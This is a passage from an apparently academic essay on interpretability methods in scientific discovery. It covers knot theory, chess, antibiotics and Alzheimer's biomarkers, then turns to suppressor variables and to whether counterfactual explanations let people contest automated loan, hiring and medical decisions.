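| The feature causes the outcome | People would default less often if they switched provider | An experiment that changes the feature, or well-founded causal assumptions |

The second claim could easily be true and the third false, because the choice of provider may correlate with age or income. The records should preferably come from another lender, since a quirk in how the first lender collects its data would affect both the training and the test.

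An explanation computed from the model supports only the first claim. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a paper on automated scientific discovery, calls this a fundamental limitation of the approach, because interpretability research interprets the model, not the world. Some researchers have still gone from the first claim to a discovery, but in each case something other than the explanation confirmed it.

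### A theorem about knots

The best-known early case comes from pure mathematics, where the final test is a proof. A knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent. Some invariants come from algebra and others from geometry. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

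They trained a neural network to predict one algebraic invariant, a whole number called the signature, from a long list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of the knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25%, and never missed by more than 2. This suggested that there was a pattern, though not what it was. To find out, the team computed how sensitive the network's error $L$ was to each measurement $x_i$, averaged over all the knots in a data set $\mathcal{X}$:

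$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Three measurements stood out, and a new network given only those three was just as accurate. This led the mathematicians to combine them into a single quantity, which they named the natural slope. A simple linear model using only the slope was also right 78% of the time, so the slope contained everything about the signature that the large network had learned.

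Their first conjecture was that twice the signature, $\sigma(K)$, never differs from the slope of a knot $K$ by more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2$$

Several large data sets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The team managed to construct knots that broke it. They then brought in another measurement that the attribution had ranked highly, the injectivity radius, and proved a revised statement:

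$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The proof does not depend on the network or the attribution, so it would hold even if the attribution had pointed to the right measurements by luck.

Davies and colleagues used the same approach on a 40-year-old conjecture in the mathematics of symmetry. Attribution showed that edges of one type were unusually common in the parts of large graphs that influenced the network's predictions. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graphs, and they proved a formula based on it. Proving a stronger version of the formula would settle the old conjecture. They checked the stronger version by computer on about three million cases but did not prove it, and the knot conjecture had shown that such checks can guarantee little.

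### Chess plans that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for ideas that human players lack. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find a sparse vector for that direction, they minimized the sum of the absolute values of its entries, subject to constraints describing the concept.

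Most such directions would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it from examples and then play more like AlphaZero. They then tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always worked better. This second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

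Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. One improved from 0% to 42% correct, and another only from 38% to 44%. Each set contained just 12 or 16 puzzles, so the four players solved five, three, two and one more than before. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, so practice or luck could account for some of the gain.

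The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible standard for a program this strong, but it measures whether the players had picked up AlphaZero's ideas, not whether they won more games. The players' comments are some evidence that the ideas were new to them. One grandmaster called a pawn advance in front of White's own king "not natural" after seeing why it worked.

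### Hypotheses in biology and medicine

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong, Zheng and colleagues used a model's explanations to form hypotheses about antibiotics, then tested them by experiment. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells, and trained neural networks to predict both effects for about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, a search algorithm identified the part of the molecule that accounted for the predicted antibiotic activity. This gave the researchers candidate classes of antibiotics instead of a list of unrelated molecules. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in these classes. One class worked against drug-resistant *S. aureus*, including in infected mice.

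*Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a review of models that simulate cells, describes another case from ProteinTalks, a project that measured how the proteins in cells respond to interventions. SHAP values from the project's model suggested that the protein AKR1C3 plays a part in drug resistance. The researchers then reduced the cells' production of the protein with siRNA, short pieces of RNA that silence a chosen gene, and the result supported the hypothesis. This experiment bears on the third claim because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. The review calls the case an exception and attributes its success to unusually rich data and the follow-up experiment.

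A recent medical case goes only as far as the second claim. Prima Mente, a neurology AI company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The interpretability company Goodfire then examined how Pleiades did this and reported the results in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. With a sparse autoencoder and an attribution method, it traced most of the model's performance to nine internal features, all strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's, to matter most.

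They tested the idea without Pleiades, by building a simple statistical model from fragment lengths alone. The model used 11 measurements chosen from 2,478 candidates. They applied it to 25 people from a separate study and measured the probability that it scores a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Simple model based on | Result on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
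|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, which is some evidence of a real association. But it overlaps widely with the other intervals, so 25 people are too few to establish that fragment length is the better signal. On data about Parkinson's disease, the final model did no better than guessing (0.51), which suggests that it does not simply detect any brain disease. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or merely the way the samples were collected, and that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism. Tests on larger groups were under way when Goodfire published the results.

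Attempts to read gene regulation from a model have gone less well. Models trained on gene activity in single cells use attention weights, which control how much a model draws on one gene when it processes another. Some researchers have interpreted a large weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that the weights mostly show which genes are active together. Two genes can be active together because a third switches both on, and researchers can measure joint activity without a neural network.

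Correlated inputs cause similar problems elsewhere in biology. People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, and *Transformer models in genomics* warns that attribution methods are sensitive to such correlations. If two variants nearly always occur together, a model can predict equally well from either, regardless of which one affects the body.

### A useful feature that predicts nothing

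In all these examples, the highlighted feature was at least associated with the outcome. But a model can also rely heavily on a feature that has no association with the outcome, which statisticians call a *suppressor variable*. A model's reliance on a feature therefore does not show that the feature is associated with the outcome.

Suppose the amount a borrower repays in the first year always equals his savings, $z$. The bank sees only his account balance, $x_1$, which also includes whatever is left of his last salary, $n$. It can work out the leftover salary from his payslips and records it as a second feature, $x_2$. If savings and leftover salary are independent, we have

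$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The table shows four equally common borrowers, with amounts in thousands of euros. The best model predicts the repayment exactly by subtracting the leftover salary from the balance, so the two features have equally large weights, 1 for the balance and −1 for the leftover salary.

| Borrower | Savings $z$ (= repayment) | Leftover salary $x_2$ | Balance $x_1$ | Prediction $x_1 - x_2$ |
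|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Borrowers with no leftover salary (A and C) repay 2 on average, and so do those with a leftover salary of 2 (B and D), so leftover salary alone doesn't predict repayment. It improves the model's predictions only by distinguishing B from C, who have the same balance. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from the weight of −1 that people with money left over at the end of the month repay less.

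SHAP can be even more misleading here. Borrower C has a prediction of 3, and the average is 2. His balance of 3 is exactly average, so if SHAP treats the features as independent, it assigns 0 to his balance and the whole difference of 1 to his lack of leftover salary. A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation between the features does only a little better. The expected repayment is 2 given only his balance, 2 given only his leftover salary, and 3 given both, so each feature is assigned half the difference.

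A counterfactual explanation has the same weakness. If the bank requires a prediction of 3, it could tell borrower B that it would have approved him with a leftover salary of 0 and the same balance. But if he had spent the leftover 2,000 euros, his balance would also have fallen by 2,000, and the prediction would still have been 1.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses this structure mathematically. In a more general version, $x_2$ need not match the disturbance in $x_1$ exactly. If the two disturbances have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear model satisfies $w_2/w_1 = -c\,s_1/s_2$. When $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ is twice $s_2$, the weight on the seemingly useless feature $x_2$ is 1.6 times as large in magnitude as the weight on the informative feature $x_1$.

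Suppressors are probably common in real data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses the patient's age to correct for this. A doctor who saw age highlighted might conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

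### Defining the question first

Haufe and colleagues build a general criticism of the field on such cases. Their central condition is the statistical association property. A method that assigns an importance $e_j$ to each feature $x_j$ has this property if

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

A feature may count as important only if it is associated with the target $y$. Some argue that researchers rely on this requirement whenever they use attributions to make scientific discoveries, to choose what to change in the world, or even to judge a model against expert knowledge. LIME, SHAP, gradients, counterfactual explanations and several other popular methods do not meet it.

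Using a simple model, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, does not solve this problem, because even a model as simple as $x_1 - x_2$ is easy to misread. Checking whether the model gets worse without the highlighted feature does not solve it either. Without leftover salary, the model can no longer distinguish B from C, so the check would confirm that the feature matters. The second network in the knot study would also not have exposed a suppressor, since a suppressor improves predictions in a new network too.

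Haufe and colleagues conclude that developers have been designing algorithms first and looking for uses afterwards. They want developers to start from what a user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method to solve it, and test that method on data with known answers. Reynolds and Pan (2025) ran such a test in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*. They trained networks to predict the height of about 300,000 people from more than half a million genetic variants, and added artificial variants with known effects to see whether attribution methods would find them.

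The criticism is right about single features, but it doesn't make the attributions false. The loan model does use leftover salary, and an engineer deciding which data to keep needs to know that. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want this information. The whole formula is also true of the world, since repayment does equal balance minus leftover salary. A mathematician looking for a formula, as in the knot study, would want every quantity in it, including any suppressor. The mistake is to interpret a relationship between several features one feature at a time.

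The proposed condition can also be too strict. Suppose that a disease strikes everyone who carries exactly one of two gene variants, and no one else, and that half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half of the people with a given variant then fall ill, and so do half of those without it. Neither variant is associated with the disease on its own, so a method that satisfied the condition would have to give both zero, even though together they determine who falls ill. Complex genetic interactions are among the things scientists hope to discover with these methods.

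Freiesleben and colleagues had already proposed a more constructive answer in 2022. Traditional scientific models have parts that each stand for something, such as the masses in Newton's law of gravitation. The individual weights of a neural network usually don't, but the network as a whole can approximate how an outcome depends on the inputs. A researcher can therefore learn from it in five steps. She states her question formally, checks that a perfect predictor could answer it, chooses a calculation that would extract the answer from such a predictor, applies it to her actual model and data, and works out how uncertain the result is.

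Their example concerns Portuguese pupils, graded from 0 to 20. A researcher wants to know how marks in mathematics vary with marks in Portuguese. A neural network that uses everything known about the pupils predicts the mathematics mark much better than a straight line based on the Portuguese mark does: the mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9. To answer her question, she takes all pupils with a given Portuguese mark $x_p$ and averages the network's predictions $\hat{m}$ for them:

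$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{m}(X) \mid X_p = x_p\bigr]$$

She finds a clear relationship for Portuguese marks between 8 and 17. Few pupils have marks outside this range, so the confidence intervals there are wide and she would need more data.

This calculation also handles the suppressor correctly. The model's average prediction is 2 both for borrowers with no leftover salary and for those with a leftover salary of 2, so the researcher sees no association. A more common technique, the partial dependence plot, sets leftover salary to the same value for everyone and keeps the balances as they are. The resulting averages are 3 and 1, which suggest a strong effect, partly because the plot includes borrowers who could not exist, such as one with 2,000 euros of leftover salary and a balance of 1,000.

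The engineer, however, would often do better with the partial dependence plot. Averaging over real people answers the researcher's question, but it can mislead someone looking for a fault. It can reveal an association with a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Freiesleben and colleagues also stress that, without further assumptions, averaging over real people shows only associations, not causes, so a school could not conclude from it that extra Portuguese lessons would improve marks in mathematics.

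### Why a wrong hypothesis costs less

The sensitivity measure in the knot study was based on gradients, which Haufe and colleagues list among the unreliable methods. It was still good enough, because the mathematicians only needed it to decide where to look. When their first conjecture turned out to be false, they had lost only time, and they replaced it. They could also repeat the analysis as often as they liked, and they retrained the network ten times to see whether the ranking of the measurements was stable.

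A rejected loan applicant has none of these advantages. She may receive a single explanation of a single decision, with no access to the model, and whether she gets the loan may depend on that explanation. A researcher needs only some leads to be good, as long as it is practical to check the bad ones, and in research nobody has a claim that depends on one particular attribution.

Errors do little harm only if somebody tests the hypothesis before people act on it. Haufe and colleagues warn against using explanations of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care to choose treatments, because changing a symptom may lower the predicted risk without affecting the illness. Similarly, if the fragment length signal for Alzheimer's turns out to reflect how the laboratory handled the samples, the researchers can drop it and will have lost some money and effort, but if a clinic had already begun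 to diagnose people with it, the mistake would harm patients.

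## Explanations for contesting a decision

If the woman whom the bank refused a loan thinks the refusal was a mistake, she has to persuade the bank, or someone with power over it, to reopen her case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability by the information she needs for this, which is information she can use as a basis for demanding that the bank revoke its decision. The paper uses "revoke" as shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction and a new run of the software.

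She can contest the decision with information that doesn't explain it. If the bank told her that the model's prediction for her was very uncertain, she would have an argument for a second look, even though she still would not know why the bank rejected her. The information can also concern something other than the model's inner workings, such as her file, which may contain the mistake. Huang and Grote allow her to have expert help, and they assume for simplicity that software decides alone. If a loan officer sees the score and makes the final decision, she also has to find out how the officer used it, because people can misuse a sound score or compensate for a bad one.

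### How much evidence is enough

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the bank ought to review the case. It meets the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition requires information to meet only the triggering standard, which varies with the law or the customs of the field.

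Suppose the applicant learns that a late payment lowered her score, and replies that she has never paid late. Her reply should be enough to trigger a review, but it is not enough to reverse the refusal, because someone who did pay late could write the same letter. To reverse it, she needs evidence that the account belongs to her namesake, and the bank has to recalculate her score. If her income had been 35 instead of 40, even the corrected score would have been only 15, below the threshold of 20, and the bank would still have refused the loan despite its error about the payment.

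The value of an explanation also depends on how the bank reviews the decision. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities. An employee may make a new decision without the software, make one that takes its assessment into account, or check the data and run the software again. The software may also make a new decision without human involvement. If the employee ignores the software, an explanation of the old decision has little effect on the new one. If the bank runs the software again, the result will be the same unless somebody has found an error in the data.

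Alfrink and colleagues (2023), whose definition Huang and Grote contrast with their own, use "contestability" more broadly. They want it to protect people against "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust algorithmic decision-making" by ensuring that humans can intervene. On this view, a bank makes its decisions more contestable by opening an appeals office, and the term also covers disputes about whether the bank should use the model at all. On the narrow definition, the appeals office does little for an applicant who doesn't know what to appeal against.

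Huang and Grote prefer the narrow definition because the information that shows a model to be fit for a whole population may be quite different from what one person needs to dispute one decision. The narrow definition is therefore better for judging an explanation method, since one can ask whether a given applicant could build a case on a given explanation. But it barely covers procedure. A bank could give applicants excellent information and then ignore every complaint, and Huang and Grote accept that contesting a decision also requires background conditions such as legal safeguards.

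### Contestation, recourse and justification

The bank could tell the applicant that it would approve her if she earned 10,000 euros more. This is advice about recourse, because she would have to change her circumstances to get a better decision in future. If she answers "that missed payment is not mine", she is contesting the decision the bank has already made. Justification concerns whether the bank should use this model on anybody.

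| | Recourse | Contestation | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A better decision next time | A review or reversal of a past decision | Grounds for using the model on everyone |
| Starting assumption | The decision was valid | The decision may be wrong | The bank still has to make its case |
| Who has to do the work | The applicant, by changing her situation | The applicant, by finding the error | Developers and the bank, by testing the model |
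| Relation between the parties | Cooperative | Adversarial | Experts give assurances to the public |

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation in terms of what the bank is trying to predict. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would probably not have repaid the loan, and wants to change both that fact and the decision. An applicant who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid, so only the decision has to change. If the two are confused and the woman in the example follows the advice about income, she may spend years working towards a higher salary to make up for somebody else's late payment. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, similarly object to the emphasis on recourse because it takes the decision as given and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the system's designers to the people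 it affects.

Recourse and contestation also place different requirements on the software. Advice about recourse is useful only if the bank still uses the same model when the applicant returns, or has promised to honour the advice. To contest the refusal, she needs an explanation of the model as it was when the bank refused her, so the bank has to compute the explanation at that time or keep a copy of the model. Wachter and colleagues discuss both requirements.

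Links between features matter for recourse too. The applicant may be able to earn more only by changing jobs, which would lower her score with a lender that rewards long employment. A standard counterfactual misses this effect because it changes one value and holds the others fixed. Changing one value at a time is reasonable for finding mistakes in a file, however, because a clerk can enter one number wrongly and all the others correctly. Wachter and colleagues defend their method partly for this reason.

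Justification depends on a different kind of evidence, such as the model's track record on thousands of people. It also involves judgements about what to predict. For example, a model that predicts a patient's health costs may be a poor guide to how much care the patient needs. Ordinary applicants can't do these checks, so Huang and Grote expect experts to do them and publish the results, for instance in a *model card*, a short document about a model's performance and the choices behind it. How well a model has been tested still doesn't settle whether it is right about a particular applicant.

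### The hope that one explanation could do both

Wachter and colleagues first made the case for using counterfactual explanations in disputes. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it and obtain a better one later, and they argued that counterfactuals could do all three. A counterfactual is easy to read, and the deployer can provide one without making the whole model understandable or revealing much about its trade secrets or other customers.

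In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it has recorded an income of £30,000 and that £45,000 would have been enough. An applicant who actually earns £50,000 learns that the bank's records are wrong, while one who does earn £30,000 learns what income to aim for before applying again. The same explanation can therefore support contestation or recourse, depending on whether the recorded income is correct.

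Selbst and Barocas objected that the only example of contestation in the 2017 paper involved inaccurate or missing data, and concluded that counterfactuals are mostly useful for recourse. If an applicant's file is correct but they think the bank's rule is unreasonable, they can't tell from the two income figures whether they're right.

They also found that people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a rule to a judgement about it. Their best example is a model for patients with pneumonia, studied by Caruana and colleagues (2015), that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something is wrong. The pattern was real, but it arose because asthma patients monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and received faster treatment. In another well-known case, LIME revealed that a model for telling wolves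 from huskies relied on snow in the background.

Intuition may help a loan applicant less than it helps an expert debugging a model. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a LIME explanation in which asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval. She would find this absurd and might conclude that the model had made a mistake about her. But they prove that even a correct intuition establishes only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. In the asthma and snow cases, the experts who successfully used intuition were debugging a model, so they needed only to decide that it required more work.

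Intuition is less useful when a pattern is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas mention a study in which employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a different web browser from the one supplied with their computer. A rejected applicant who learned that her browser had counted against her could not say whether the pattern was a coincidence or a sign of some relevant trait. People are also good at inventing reasons for a pattern after they see it. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been photographed in snow, and they suspect that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

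Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, who made the original proposal, became more cautious about what a person can do with a single explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) warns that a counterfactual helps a person judge a decision only if it concerns a fact that matters to them. They also doubt that approximations such as LIME are useful to decision subjects. An expert who knows where an approximation breaks down can use it for debugging, but someone who doesn't know its limits may be misled.

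### When the ground is discrimination

Huang and Grote test counterfactual explanations on three kinds of faulty decision, beginning with discrimination. Their example, taken from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. The software that rejected him took account of a personality test. The resulting lawsuit alleged that the test was irrelevant to such work and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions.

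Behm's case depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better test result. If this is false, he can hardly blame the test. Even if it is true, he still has to show that his illness caused the poor result and that it makes no relevant difference to how he does the job. He had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his work had not suffered. Another applicant with the same illness, test result and counterfactual might have no such reports, or might have had trouble at work. The employer's software has none of this information, so it cannot pick out the counterfactuals that would help a particular applicant.

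An applicant needs less additional evidence when the explanation cites a feature the employer may not use. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to justify a demand. It does not settle whether the decision was legal because, as Wachter and colleagues note, the law sometimes permits the use of a protected characteristic.

They also warn against concluding that race had no effect on a decision because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Their law school model predicted lower grades for black students, but the counterfactuals changed race for only two of the five students, both black. The white students would have learned nothing about the effect of race from their explanations, even though the same model scored them.

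A search designed for recourse is even less likely to reveal discrimination. Good advice has to concern things people can change, so developers hold race, sex and age fixed in the search. Yet most of the features that a decision maker is forbidden to use are ones people cannot change. A job applicant cannot act on "If you were three years younger, you would have got an interview", but could use it as evidence of discrimination. The same problem arises with the loan applicant's missed payment. Nobody can undo a real late payment, so a recourse tool would sensibly leave it out and recommend a higher income, and she would not find out that the bank had somebody else's payment on her file.

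Huang and Grote conclude that an applicant should not have to rely on the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In one of their examples, a company would have hired Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, which its method counts as the smallest change. It would also have hired him if he were white. They argue that he may use the second fact to contest the decision, however large a change the method considers it, because any measure that compares such different features is open to dispute. They add that the feature must be inadmissible in that context and that the decision must depend on it robustly enough to justify a review.

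To rule out discrimination, somebody has to check combinations of features as well as single ones. Suppose an employer invites everyone with a score of at least 20, and its model adds 5 points for being white and 5 for being a man. A black woman scores 12. If she were white, or if she were a man, she would score 17 and the employer would still reject her. A white man with the same qualifications would score 22. She could test race and sex separately, see no change in the decision either time, and wrongly conclude that neither had affected it. For $k$ suspect features with two possible values each, the number of alternatives to check is

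$$2^k - 1$$

The number of possible combinations of one or more features is 3 for two features, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The list of suspect features can be long because it includes stand-ins, such as a postcode in a segregated city.

The growth is a serious problem for a person who has to read the results or may ask only a few questions, but less so for a computer. At the speed reported for LIME, a laptop could check a million alternatives in about ten minutes. A willing employer could therefore check every combination of a moderate number of features and report only those that change the decision. In a dispute, though, the employer has little reason to do this voluntarily, and the applicant depends on the employer to choose honestly which combinations to report.

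A counterfactual about race or sex concerns one person and does not show how a model treats a group. If a model deducted points from women in one city and from men in another, the overall approval rates for men and women could be equal, but a woman just below the threshold in the first city would still have a valid complaint. Conversely, Selbst and Barocas observe that a person who sees only her own result can't tell how often the software rejects people like her. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals do not provide the statistics needed to assess a model for bias.

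### When the pattern does not fit the person

A model can be accurate in general, use only permitted features and still be wrong about someone. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts the risk of chronic fatigue from people's habits and basic medical history. It assigns a high risk to Yaojun, a vegan man, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia, which causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and people with this condition tend to have too much iron, so the usual reason for treating a vegan diet as a risk does not apply to him.

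The counterfactual helps Yaojun because he already knew his diagnosis, but not that the prediction depended on his diet. If the model is right about 95% of patients, he now has an argument that he belongs to the other 5%. That argument is probably good enough to trigger a review, but not to overturn the prediction. Thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and fatigue, so he may still be at high risk even if he has refuted the reasoning behind the prediction.

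Yaojun was also lucky to receive this counterfactual rather than a true but useless one about, for example, sleep. To choose the useful one for each patient, the hospital would have to know where and why its model goes wrong, and then it would probably have corrected the model already. Yaojun also had to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia and his own illness to understand the counterfactual. Advice to earn more or get another year of experience is much easier to understand.

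Huang and Grote compare this difficulty to visiting a doctor about an unexplained headache. The patient knows her own life best, but may not realise which part of it matters until the doctor asks. Similarly, Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but might not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people a case worker who knows the field, the law and the model, and who could help them use a limited number of what-if queries. Paying case workers would remove much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is reasonable.

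### When the data or the calculation is wrong

The case for counterfactuals is strongest when a decision rests on a plain mistake. Huang and Grote describe a woman, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio may be wrong because a clerk mistyped something, the bank's data are out of date or the software uses the wrong formula. If the bank tells her which ratio would have been low enough, she can calculate her own, see that it is already below the limit and demand a correction. She doesn't need to understand statistics or how the model works.

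Such an explanation can also shorten the search for wrong data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have wrong data about them corrected. But Wachter and colleagues point out that this right does not oblige an organisation to reveal which records most affected a decision. Someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of entries, whereas a counterfactual picks out a few that mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if an applicant proves the data were wrong, and the correct data would have led to approval, the bank can defend its refusal only by casting doubt on its own model.

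All this depends on the explanation mentioning the incorrect entry. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, regardless of which entries are wrong. The loan applicant could therefore receive only the counterfactual about her income, which the bank had recorded correctly, and never learn of the missed payment recorded by mistake.

Huang and Grote propose a simpler remedy: show people the data on file and ask whether it is correct. They say this guarantees that any error in the input will be discovered. That is too strong, because people overlook things, and a long file is tedious to check. A wrong formula may not be visible in the file unless the bank also shows the ratio it calculated. For a large file, it would help to show both the data and which entries affected the decision. But the loan applicant's file has only three entries. If the bank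 had sent her those, she would have seen the missed payment at once, whichever counterfactual came with them.

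## Causes of a decision and reasons for it

SHAP's attribution of −10 for the missed payment shows the loan applicant what lowered her score, but not whether the bank was right to hold a late payment against her. An engineer can find the cause by changing the entry and running the model again, but rerunning the model can't show whether the bank had a good reason. That depends on whether late payers default more often, what the law lets a bank consider, and whether she was the one who paid late.

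The two can come apart in either direction:

| Fact | Did it lower her score? | Is it a good reason to refuse her? |
|---|---|---|
| A late payment that she made | Yes | Yes, if late payers default more often and the law lets the bank use this |
| A late payment that her namesake made | Yes | No, because it has nothing to do with her |
| A large private debt that is missing from her file | No | Yes, because she may be unable to repay another loan |

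An engineer debugging the model can do most of his work knowing only the causes of a decision. A judge needs both the causes and the reasons, to establish what the bank acted on and then whether that was a lawful ground. The applicant also needs both, to know what to dispute and whether she has a case.

Philosophers similarly distinguish motivating reasons, which move a person to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows that the blood service will test it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting patients at risk.

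A loan model deducts ten points for a missed payment because, in training, that weight fitted past loans. The model has no motives. Any reasons belong to the people who decided what to predict, which data to use and where to set the threshold.

### An argument for a right to explanation

Some laws already entitle people to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, asks whether people have a moral right to one, whatever the law provides. Her argument has five premises:

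1. People have a right against decision-makers if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and costs no more than everyone affected could reasonably accept.
2. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy* when they deal with powerful institutions that they cannot avoid.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other information does.
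5. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

It follows that people have a right to explanation against such institutions.

People should be capable of informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and have mistakes corrected. For the loan applicant, this could mean commenting on a proposed scoring rule, arranging her finances so that she qualifies, and getting her namesake's late payment off her file. Her interest in being able to do these things is important because the bank has power over her, knows things she doesn't, and controls something she can hardly do without. None of this depends on computers, and Vredenburgh's opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what crime he is accused of.

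Her real example of the threat comes from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its details were secret, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

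The fourth premise is less obvious, because a person can sometimes contest a decision with evidence alone. Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder, never received an explanation from the employers who rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on the personality test, and that was enough for his father to file a complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have recognised the score as a possible ground for complaint. Similarly, somebody who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score can't challenge the employer's reason until she knows it, and she is unlikely to know that employers use the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

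This determines what an explanation has to contain. To challenge a decision or comment on a rule, a person needs the rule and the main reasons for it, such as "we deduct ten points for a missed payment because people who have paid late default more often". To plan ahead, she needs the rule and some knowledge of what helps people repay loans. Vredenburgh emphasises that this second kind of explanation is about borrowers in general, not about the model. A counterfactual such as "an income of 50 would have been enough" therefore doesn't provide this kind of explanation.

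The main difficulty is that a simple explanation may be too crude to use, while one tailored to each person would require a great deal of data and staff time. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people only a general description of the rules and free experts who can help them apply it. An Australian programme for detecting welfare fraud shows that a general description can be enough. The software spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the software would record 1,000 dollars for every fortnight and demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to while she had no income. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could see what was wrong with their own notices without individual explanations.

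Unlike that method, a large neural network can't be described in one sentence. For such models Vredenburgh relies on computer scientists' tools, such as simpler models that imitate the complicated one, and describes such explanations as cheap. But these tools cover only part of what she asks for. They approximate the rule without giving any reason for it, and she acknowledges that finding out what makes people repay takes social science. The fifth premise is therefore more secure for a scorecard with three features than for a network with millions of weights. She accepts that the right may rule out an opaque system altogether where the stakes are high and an institution is handing out harms or entitlements.

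### Asking an opaque system for reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that there are good motives for wanting explanations, but argues that opaque systems often can't supply what people want. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. This may be true, but to judge the decision she also has to know why loan history counts. It might count because it shows how people handle credit, or only because affluent people tend to have a long loan history. The second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench existing inequality.

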